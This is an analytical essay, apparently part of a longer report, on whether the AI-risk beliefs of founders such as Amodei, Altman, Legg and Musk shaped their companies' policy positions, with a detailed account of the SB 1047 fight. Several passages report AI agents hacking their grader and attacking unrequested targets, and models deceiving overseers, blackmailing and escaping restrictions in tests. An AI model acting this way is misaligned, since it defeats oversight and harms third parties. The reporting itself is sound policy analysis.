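The best evidence is Anthropic's persistence, and it is mildly favourable to the company. Amodei returned to the subject of the June paper on 30 November, less than two weeks after the listing, with a stronger request. If the paper had been only a sales pitch for the shares, Anthropic could have dropped the subject once it had sold them. Nolan reports that Amodei asked lawmakers to limit recursive self-improvement and proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait itself. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior leaders, from building models to work on safety and security.

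Anthropic's leaked draft bill is evidence for the other side, because it included no such limit. Cimino, of the company's federal affairs team, said that some ideas, such as those in Amodei's first essay on pacing, were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language (quoted in Mowshowitz). Amodei's essay was only weeks old, but Favaro and Clark had already proposed an option to slow down in June.

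A harder test would come if Anthropic lost its lead. A limit on the pace of development would then help keep it in second place, so a company that had wanted the limit to protect its lead would probably stop asking for one.

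## What founders believed about the risks of AI

Nearly all the best-known founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI warned about AI before they had an AI product to sell. Their statements are dated, so it is fairly easy to apply the priority test, which checks whether the warnings came before the products. It is harder to show that their beliefs later decided what their companies asked of governments.

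### What they said before the money

Shane Legg has the longest record of statements about AI risk. His 2008 doctoral thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", ended with a warning that a superintelligent machine would have close to absolute power. Two years later he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* repeated the remark when Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $500 million. NZEdge also quotes his view that human extinction would "probably occur" eventually. The quote is less alarming in context, because Legg went on to distinguish extinction within a million years from extinction within a year of human-level AI. He put the chance of the latter at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody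 had a good estimate.

Legg gained little by talking like this. He told TIME that he used to bring up the arrival and risks of human-level AI to see how people reacted, because many found the subject "completely bonkers".

Hassabis left less in writing from those years. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes Hassabis warning Musk in 2012 that machines might surpass people and dispose of them, but that is a recollection from a decade later. The terms of DeepMind's sale to Google are better evidence. According to NZEdge, Google agreed to set up a board to review the safety and ethics of AI, which suggests the sellers cared about more than money, since they could have used their bargaining power to seek a higher price instead.

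Sam Altman wrote two blog posts about the risks of AI in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. In the second post, he asked governments to regulate the technology and said that ideal regulation would slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys. He thanked several people for reading drafts, especially Dario Amodei.

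By June 2015, Sam Altman had joked at a conference that AI would most likely end the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*). He also said that if he were President Obama, he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research. His fear of AI and his excitement about its commercial potential were therefore both present at the start, so there is no need to explain either as something invented later to hide the other.

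In 2014, Musk compared building AI to "summoning the demon" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*). He also gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, for research on AI risk (GiveWell, 2015, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*). The gift was small relative to Musk's wealth but large for the field, where two other institutes each had budgets of about $1 million a year.

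Musk and Altman founded OpenAI with several others in December 2015 and said they wanted AI to be as widely distributed as possible, so that no single company or person would control it. Within a week, Scott Alexander attacked this reasoning in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagined a nuclear bomb that is as easy to build as a Model T and destroys a hemisphere if the builder makes a mistake. An elite then posts the instructions to every household so that no country can monopolise the bomb. Wide distribution protects people from a tyrant with the only AI, but if the main danger is that builders lose control, it makes things worse by adding builders. Altman had described the danger of losing control in February, but OpenAI's founding principle addressed the danger of one party controlling AI.

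Amodei moved from biology to AI in 2014. In June 2016, while working at Google, he was the lead author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper discusses five ways a badly designed system could cause accidents, using a cleaning robot as its main example. One is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its vision. The others are harmful side effects, supervision that is impractical to give often, dangerous experimentation while learning, and failure in situations unlike those in training.

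The paper shows that Amodei took the technical problem seriously before he had a company, but it is weaker evidence of a safety belief than it looks. He and his co-authors wrote that people can discuss accidents usefully without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it can make the discussion too speculative. The 2017 interview that Alexander cites, about an arms race between developers, is better evidence that Amodei feared a catastrophe.

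### The 2023 statement and the numbers since

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "[m]itigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman and Hassabis among the signatories, together with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who founded modern AI. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories, including top executives from three leading AI companies. Amodei and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, did not sign (IT Brew, 2023).

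The statement did not ask governments for anything specific or commit any company to anything, so a signature on it, like one on the White House accord, is weak evidence of the signer's motives. It is now useful mainly as a record that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been warned.

Some leaders have put numbers on the danger:

| Who and when | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
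| Legg, 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Extinction within a year of human-level AI, if its makers build it badly |
| Amodei, October 2023, on a podcast | 10 to 25% | Something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation |
| Musk, March 2025 | 10 to 20% | AI annihilating humanity |
| Hassabis, July 2025, on a podcast | "Non-zero" and probably not negligible | Catastrophe from AI |
| Amodei, September 2025, at an Axios event | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |

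The speakers were answering different questions and none of them showed a calculation, so the differences between their answers mean little. But several people who run AI companies put the odds of disaster far higher than any regulator would accept from an airline.

In Altman's latest statement, dated 30 November, he and Greg Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They did not estimate the risk, or say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The fear and the wish for rules are both close to those of 2015.

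#### Amodei's essays of 2026

Amodei has explained his beliefs at the greatest length. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, suddenly appearing in a data centre. A national security adviser would first ask whether this country was hostile, then whether terrorists or a dictator could use it and what it would do to the economy.

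Amodei rejects two common views about whether AI systems will become hostile. The first is that they will simply do what their developers train them to do, and he cites deception, blackmail and cheating that developers have already seen in tests. The second is that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. He replies that this view treats a vague argument about incentives as proof, and that real models pick up a wide range of humanlike personalities from the text they learn from rather than pursuing one narrow goal.

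His own argument assumes less. He says that models behave in strange ways nobody intended, that some of this behaviour will be coherent, persistent and destructive, and that the damage will grow with the models' abilities. He concludes that misalignment is "a real risk with a measurable probability", though first principles don't make it likely, and that humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively.

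In January 2026, Amodei wanted only limited rules. He wrote that regulation can destroy value and coerce people who doubt the risks, and that there was some chance the doubters were right. He thought much stronger action would depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. Eight months later, he said he had that evidence. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. This was reward hacking, which his 2016 paper had described, on a much larger scale. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

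He also said he had rejected a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive or scheme to any real extent. Studying them to make later models safe, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

The order of events somewhat favours the view that Amodei's beliefs shaped what he asked for. In January he said what would change his mind, and his request changed after something of that kind happened. But he was also the judge of whether it had happened, and by September a slower pace suited a company in the lead. Quartz had already read the January essay as partly a positioning statement, but that is true of almost anything a chief executive publishes at that length, and it does not show whether he believed what he wrote.

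### Leaders who discount the danger

LeCun responded to the 2023 statement by saying that superhuman AI did not exist, and that nobody could usefully discuss how to make it safe until there was a design for an AI as smart as a dog. He has long argued that language models lack a real understanding of the physical world and cannot plan. In a 2019 essay, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador also wrote that the drive to dominate evolved in social animals such as humans and does not come from intelligence alone.

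Later events have undermined the argument about ability. Landymore mentions in passing that an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, appeared in November 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also coordinated with one another over many steps. The argument about motives is stronger, but it works mainly against people who think AI will inevitably seek power, and Amodei is not one of them. He worries that training will go wrong in ways nobody predicts, and a system can do great harm that way without seeking power.

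Mark Zuckerberg said in a live broadcast in 2017 that people who drum up doomsday scenarios were "pretty irresponsible", since AI would save lives through safer cars and better diagnosis. In a July 2024 letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", he argued that publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, makes AI safer because more people can inspect it and no single company controls it. He added that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so giving them away cost Meta less than it would cost a closed competitor. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

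Jensen Huang of Nvidia objects mostly to the effects of warnings about AI. On a podcast in January 2026, he said that talk of the end of the world scares people away from investing in work that would make AI safer. He also said that chief executives who ask governments for more regulation have a conflict of interest. Both points could be true whether the danger is large or small.

In his 2023 essay comparing AI executives to bootleggers, Marc Andreessen wrote that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also complained that believers in catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis. That complaint was reasonable in 2023. Since then, developers have run many such tests, and some systems have deceived their overseers or escaped their restrictions without being alive.

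### From a founder's belief to a company's position

The claim that founders' beliefs cause company positions has three premises:

1. The founder believes that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. The founder has the power to decide what the company asks of governments.
3. Without the belief, the founder would have had the company ask for something else.

The founders' early statements are good evidence that they believe AI is dangerous. The dates of the statements matter because people who already know where their interest lies tend to read the evidence in its favour, sincerely and without noticing. In a bargaining experiment reported in 1995, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same file on a motorcycle accident and asked them to settle the damages. When the students learned which side they represented before reading the file, 28% of the pairs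 failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards.

Legg, Altman, Musk and probably Amodei formed their view of the danger before they had large financial stakes in AI. Huang has sold the chips throughout. But once they had companies, the founders also came to believe that a pause is not feasible, that their own company is more careful than its rivals, and that the world is better off if it stays in front. These later beliefs bear most directly on policy, and they are also convenient for the founders. A sceptic can therefore accept that Amodei has feared AI for a decade and still doubt his judgement about what should be done about it.

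The founders differ more in how much power they have within their companies than in what they believe about AI risk. Legg, who has worried about the risks longest, helps run a laboratory inside Google, but the parent company makes the policy submissions. Hassabis can persuade Sundar Pichai but cannot overrule him. LeCun never controlled Meta's position either, and he left at the end of 2025 to start his own company. Of the five companies' chief executives, only Musk and Zuckerberg have firm personal control, while Altman and Amodei can be removed by their boards.

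It is hardest to show that a founder would have acted differently without the belief, because founders' stated beliefs match their companies' business models suspiciously well. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models whose weights they mostly keep secret, and their leaders fear what would happen if dangerous models spread. Meta gave its models away while its chief executive thought openness was safer. Nvidia profits when everyone builds AI, and its chief executive thinks warnings about AI are harmful. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups that strict rules might hurt.

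Business interests could have shaped all these opinions, but founders may also have chosen businesses that suited what they already believed. Zuckerberg dismissed the doomsayers in 2017, almost six years before Meta released its first Llama language model. Altman asked for regulation before he had an AI company that it could protect. Founders' beliefs also don't always match what their companies do. xAI released the weights of its Grok-1 model in March 2024, although Musk is among the people in the industry most frightened of AI.

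The founders' beliefs almost certainly affected which AI companies exist. Musk and Altman would have had little reason to start OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 if they had not worried about AI. The evidence that founders' beliefs shaped their policy positions is weaker, because self-interest could nearly always explain what they asked for as well.

### The argument that careful developers should lead

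Founders who fear AI may still decide to build it. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that if so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Their later lawsuit made the email public. Most of the companies now competing were founded on some version of this argument.

The argument for a careful company building powerful AI assumes that someone will build it anyway, that the builder's care makes a real difference to the danger, and that the company making the argument is more careful than the one it would displace. It also assumes that the company's entry won't speed up the race, or push rivals into cutting corners, by enough to cancel the benefit.

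The history is evidence against the last two. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google and DeepMind. Amodei and others then left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI because he trusted none of them. Each group thought it would be the careful one, and they cannot all have been right. Four laboratories are now racing, whereas OpenAI's founders worried about one. Perhaps the race would have happened anyway, with worse people in it, but the founders were not neutral judges of whether it would have.

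Amodei gives the most developed defence in his November essay. He writes that the risk from AI depends on how developers build and test their systems, and that people who ask whether AI is worth the risk wrongly treat it as fixed. He argues that a careful company can reduce the risk for everyone through what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which it publishes its safety methods and competitors copy its practices because they want the same customers and staff. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people.

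He insists that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that the method works better for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Anthropic therefore has a safety reason to win, even though winning also harms safety. Nobody has measured either effect, so an executive who wants to win can easily judge the benefit to be larger than the harm.

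People who share Amodei's fears about AI can still disagree with him about policy. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) calls for AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. He would have American developers resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely.

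Much of this disagreement is about how long safety takes. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low requires many years. Suppose the leading country is eighteen months ahead (an invented figure). If safety takes one year, the leader can do that work and still be in front. If it takes ten, no realistic lead is long enough, and the rivals would need an agreement. The careful-leader argument is therefore much stronger under Amodei's estimate than under Lifland's, and it is uncomfortable that Amodei's estimate also justifies his own company's work.

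A founder who sincerely believes the argument should welcome industry-wide rules and be willing to give up some of a lead, while one who uses it as an excuse will always conclude that the lead is too short. Anthropic's training delay in November is a small example of giving up some of a lead.

### Elon Musk

Musk's record is the hardest for both accounts to explain. He warned early about the risks of AI, gave money and signed the 2023 pause letter, then started xAI within months. He supported SB 1047, which most of the industry opposed. He had helped found OpenAI as a safeguard against concentrated power, but OpenAI says he demanded majority ownership and control of the company in 2017. OpenAI is not a neutral source, because it has fought him in court, but it published emails to support its claim.

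Musk's estimate of the danger has hardly moved. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) reports that Senator Cruz attributed the same 10% to 20% range to him in September 2026. But his view of what anyone can do about it has changed. In a July interview with *The Economist*, which the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) summarised, Musk said that he could see no way to halt AI and robotics. He added that even if a stop button existed, people should perhaps not press it, because the most likely result was abundance for everyone. Asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had the same chance of exploding, he said yes, and that his philosophy was to "enjoy the ride".

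Musk gave the interview the day before OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked a start-up (The News International, *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis*, 2026). The incident helped to turn Amodei towards slowing down but seems to have had no such effect on Musk. In August he told employees of Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion, that people would inevitably lose control of AI and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before others did. In *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, Landymore (2026) asks why it would matter who builds it first if nobody can control the result.

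In the *Economist* interview, Musk said that it would be vanity to think he could control an AI far cleverer than himself, and that the task is to give it good values, so that it cares about people and wants them to flourish. On this view, the first builder matters because it chooses the AI's values, even though it soon loses control. The reasoning is coherent, but it requires almost no restraint from anyone who accepts it. Musk can race as hard as any executive who thinks the danger is imaginary, and he can give his staff a more persuasive reason to do so.

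In early December the Russian newspaper *Vedomosti* (2026) reported Musk as saying that there is always some chance of humanity coming close to extinction, whether through natural disaster, world war or AI. That treats AI as one hazard among several rather than as something his own company is building. Amodei's estimate of the risk is at least as high as Musk's, but he thinks developers and governments can change it, and he asks for slower development. A founder's view of whether the danger can be reduced, and by whom, seems to predict a company's policy better than the founder's estimate of its probability.

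Musk told *The Economist* that the leading companies should discuss safety every week or two and examine one another's models, because officials lack the technical knowledge to judge whether a new model is fit for release (Zhao, in an article for Wallstreetcn). Competitors would have the skill to find faults and a strong incentive to report them, but also an incentive to exaggerate them. The plan would also let SpaceX see unreleased models from the companies it is trying to catch up with.

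## How companies and their employees divided over California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have put the same duties on every company training the largest AI models. By the end of August, OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, Anthropic had given it guarded approval, and Elon Musk had said that California should probably pass it. That makes it the best case so far for comparing companies with similar interests but different leaders. Employees also took sides, and about three dozen of them contradicted their employers.

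### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. It also covered versions of those models fine-tuned (trained further on extra data) at a cost above $10 million. In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described the bill's targets as models so advanced that "they are not yet known to exist", so the companies were arguing about rules for their next products.

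The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or an AI model that acted with little supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

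Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, make sure it could promptly shut the model down, and write a safety plan, which the bill called a safety and security protocol. The plan had to set out how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish the plan, with trade secrets removed, and show the full version to the state attorney general on request. The shutdown duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and were running.

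Before releasing the model, the developer would have to test it, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 it would also need a yearly outside audit, and it would have to report any safety incident within 72 hours.

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum penalties would be $100 million and then $300 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, and an injunction before any harm occurred. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider how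 good its safety plan was, how closely it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with rivals' plans for equally powerful models.

Under SB 1047, employees could tell the attorney general or the labor commissioner that a developer was breaking the safety rules, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if the developer had broken no law. The developer could not stop or punish them. The bill gave the same rights to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

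Employees helped bring about these whistleblower protections. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that legislators expanded them on the Assembly committee's recommendation in June. Shortly before, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google had published an open letter complaining that whistleblower law protected only reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were legal. The committee's analysis of the bill opens by quoting that letter. This is the clearest effect AI company employees had on SB 1047, and they achieved it by persuading legislators, without having to change their employers' minds.

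### What the August amendments removed

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) sent the Assembly Appropriations Committee a seven-page letter headed "support if amended". The company wrote that it did not support the bill as it stood and promised support only if legislators made every change it proposed. In mid-August the committee made many of those changes.

| Subject | Before the amendments | What Anthropic asked for | Final text |
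|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Must give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Company decides the contents | Must meet a duty of "reasonable care" |
| State regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | Abolish it | Division abolished; another agency and a nine-member board keep some of its powers |
| Penalties before any harm | Available, on Anthropic's reading | Only for a missing or ignored plan, false statements, or imminent catastrophe | Only for an imminent threat to public safety, though injunctions remain |
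| Liability after a catastrophe | Did not depend expressly on the quality of the plan | Make the plan's quality a factor | Plan's quality is a factor |
| Uniform public prices for computing and model access | Required | Delete | Deleted |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Required | Delete | Kept |
| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Broad protection, including contractors | Direct employees only, on breaches of the plan or false statements about it | Broad protection, including contractors |

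The amendments also removed the threat of prosecution for perjury, which had led a group of start-up founders to claim that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse.

Anthropic argued that AI safety was too young a field for the state to dictate methods. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It wanted the state to make companies publish a safety plan and punish them for lying about it, but let them decide what it contained. It also wanted a company to share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, even if someone else had misused the model.

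These requests did weaken the bill's ability to prevent harm. A state that can fine a company for a bad plan can act before anyone dies, while a court can award damages only afterwards. Liability also deters poorly when the possible damage exceeds what the defendant owns, which the economist Steven Shavell named the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the public $1 trillion and the company responsible is worth $20 billion (both figures invented). Its owners can lose at most $20 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them reason to spend on prevention as if the damage were one-fiftieth of its real size. After the worst outcomes Dario Amodei has described, there might be no court left to hear the case. A company with strong safety beliefs should have anticipated this objection, and the July letter does not address it.

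On the other hand, Anthropic was volunteering for liability, which a company interested only in profit would normally try to avoid. It called shared responsibility for catastrophes the core of its proposal, and wrote that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage the risks. But the proposal may also have served Anthropic's interests, because a court comparing safety plans would probably view the company that had published the first one favorably.

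Anthropic's request about whistleblowers is harder to reconcile with the view that safety beliefs shaped its position. It wanted to protect only reports about false statements and breaches of a company's own plan, because it feared that broader wording would encourage spurious complaints and leaks of intellectual property. But an employee who thought the plan itself was dangerously weak would then have had no new protection. The Markup found that Google, Meta and Microsoft, which openly opposed the bill, said little about the whistleblower provisions in their long letters, so Anthropic asked for more changes on this subject than they did.

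### OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day

Both companies sent letters about the amended bill on 21 August. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that the dangers the bill addressed, such as biological and nuclear weapons, were matters of national security. He said that federal agencies had the experts to deal with them, and that states would only compete for the same few people. He also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and help China, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

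Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was largely right, because Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing safety plans at all but did not say which test, audit or report would be a mistake. The threat to leave was also weak, because the bill would have applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever their offices were.

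OpenAI's argument for federal rules was better, and Anthropic partly agreed with it. In his letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, Amodei accepted that national security might in theory be best left to the federal government, but he doubted that Congress would act in time (Anthropic (2024)), and this was the companies' main disagreement. More than two years later, Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety, so Amodei's forecast was more accurate. OpenAI did support federal bills, which would have given the government's AI Safety Institute a basis in law, widened access to research computing and paid for AI education. None of them would have imposed requirements on OpenAI comparable to those in SB 1047.

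In his letter to Newsom, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was "not certain of this". He called the compliance burden feasible for companies like Anthropic. He estimated that serious misuse of AI might be possible within one to three years, but still objected to the 72-hour deadline, the checks on cloud customers and the whistleblower provisions. He did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. A year later, he told the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED that Anthropic had had "mixed feelings" about it.

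OpenAI and Anthropic were both based in San Francisco, ran similar businesses, and had already published safety policies. For both, the bill meant audits, reporting duties and a risk of large penalties. If profit alone had determined their positions, both would most likely have opposed the bill, as OpenAI did in its letter. The bill exempted any model that cost less than $100 million to train, so it fits badly with the theory that large companies welcome rules that shut out small rivals. Marc Andreessen had compared the chief executives of established companies to bootleggers, who profit from regulation, but those companies mostly fought the bill, and so did his own firm.

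Anthropic's letter to the governor is moderate evidence that safety beliefs influenced its position. A company that only wanted to weaken the bill would also have offered "support if amended". But such a company could have kept quiet after winning about half of the changes it asked for, because it had promised support only if it got them all. Anthropic instead told the governor that the bill was probably worth having, which made him slightly more likely to sign a law the company would have to obey. It also disagreed with Google, one of its main investors. The letter's hedging weakens this evidence, because Anthropic could take credit with safety advocates if the bill passed and remind other companies of its doubts if it failed.

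OpenAI's leaders could have held safety beliefs and still sent the letter, since someone who feared AI could honestly think that only the federal government was able to regulate it. But Sam Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency the year before, and a licence is a much heavier burden than a safety plan whose contents the developer mostly writes. A company motivated by fear of AI would probably have proposed amendments, as Anthropic did, or at least named the state rules it could accept on catastrophic risk. Kwon instead offered to work with states on hiring bias, deepfakes and the building of data centres.

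### Google, Meta and Musk

According to The Markup, Google warned in its letter that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. The Cyprus Mail attributes a similar complaint to Meta. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, Google had a published framework for managing catastrophic risks. It also rents out computing power on a large scale, so it would have had to check its cloud customers as well as its own models. Its opposition is what we would expect from a company protecting its profits. Demis Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but he did not decide what Google told the legislature.

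SB 1047 exposed Meta more than the other companies because Meta gives away the weights of its Llama models, which The Markup reports have been downloaded more than 300 million times. The bill would have required the original developer to take reasonable care over modified copies, unless someone had spent more than $10 million fine-tuning them. Meta can do nothing once someone has downloaded a model and removed its safeguards. In June, Rob Sherman, a Meta executive responsible for privacy policy, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" in a letter to Wiener. He added that the bill would force companies to meet testing standards that did not yet exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Anthropic made a similar point about immature standards but concluded that the state should let companies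 experiment, while Meta treated it as a reason to reject the bill.

Mark Zuckerberg also doubted the danger and thought that open models were safer. Meta's interests and his beliefs both gave the company reason to oppose SB 1047, so its letter is only weak evidence of which one shaped its position.

Musk posted on X on 26 August that it was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. His interests were mixed. xAI was well behind OpenAI, which he was suing, and a law that annoyed OpenAI may have appealed to him. But the law would also have bound xAI, which had not yet published a safety framework and so would have had more new work to do than OpenAI. Other people connected to xAI also backed the bill. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI, ran the Center for AI Safety (Fortune (2024)), whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, and xAI's head of legal later signed the employees'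 letter.

Musk had been warning about AI for a decade, so his post supporting the bill is what we would expect if safety beliefs shape policy positions. But the post also required little of him. He wrote one message about a bill that already had strong support in the legislature, and xAI did not promise to follow any of the bill's rules if it failed.

### Former employees answer OpenAI

The day after OpenAI's letter, William Saunders, formerly on the company's technical staff, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly on its policy staff, sent a reply to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote that they had joined OpenAI to make its systems safe and had resigned after losing trust in it.

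They answered Kwon's arguments in turn. The federal bills OpenAI preferred did not protect whistleblowers and would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous product. Congressional leaders had said they would not pass meaningful AI regulation, and if they ever did, federal law could override California's. OpenAI had threatened to leave Europe over the EU's AI Act but stayed. OpenAI had already agreed to most of SB 1047's requirements in voluntary commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul.

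The last point is the strongest. If OpenAI was keeping its promises, the bill's main extra burden was having to prove it, and having to pay if it had failed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company strongly disagreed with this "mischaracterization of our position" (Digital Trends).

Saunders and Kokotajlo had inside knowledge and no job to protect, but they had also left on bad terms, and they overstated some of what the bill would do. Kokotajlo told The Markup that SB 1047 would have either prevented a 2022 incident or led an employee to report it promptly. In that incident, Microsoft released an early OpenAI model, which the two men's letter identifies as GPT-4, to users in India without the approval that OpenAI's rules required. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the bill's threshold, so the bill's testing and release rules would probably not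 have applied to it.

### The employees' letter of 9 September

By early September the bill had passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. On 9 September current and former employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement supporting the bill.

The signatories wrote that "the most powerful AI models may soon pose severe risks", such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and wider access to biological weapons. They thought it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such harms and adopt reasonable safeguards (Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*). They called the bill a meaningful step forward. The statement did not mention thresholds, audits or penalties, so people who disagreed about those details could all sign it.

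Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported 113 signers, while Axios reported around 120. According to a *San Francisco Standard* breakdown cited by Tech.co, 37 of them worked at companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The rest included former employees and people at companies that had not opposed it. The signers included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic; Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI; and Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google.

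Anyone can check where the named signers worked, but for anonymous signers, readers have to trust whoever collected the signatures. The bill's sponsors later claimed the support of more than 120 "employees at frontier AI companies". Some were former employees, so this description makes the dissent inside the companies sound larger than it was.

The 37 are the most informative group. An Anthropic employee risked nothing by praising a bill that the chief executive had already called worthwhile on balance, but an OpenAI or Google employee who signed under their own name was publicly contradicting their employer on a live political question. The risk was modest, but taking it suggests sincerity, and it would be surprising if none of these people held a safety belief. They also had some self-interest, since the bill would have protected them if they reported their employer, but few employees expect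 to need that protection.

It is unknown how many of the signers' colleagues agreed with them. OpenAI had roughly 1,700 employees at the time, and fewer than 1% signed. Those who did not sign may have opposed the bill, feared for their jobs, or never seen the statement. Because the signers were self-selected, their number cannot be used to estimate opinion inside any company. The signatures show that some employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta agreed with the statement, but not whether they were a small minority or most of the research staff.

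Employees may have argued for the bill inside these companies, but no published evidence shows that they changed any company's position. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill when it reached Newsom's desk. Anthropic had changed its position in August, before the statement appeared, and Amodei gave the amendments as the reason. The statement was also poorly timed to influence the companies, since they had already committed themselves in writing and only the governor still had a decision to make. In July 2026, by contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed a letter from AI industry staff about keeping the option to slow AI down (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*).

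### The veto

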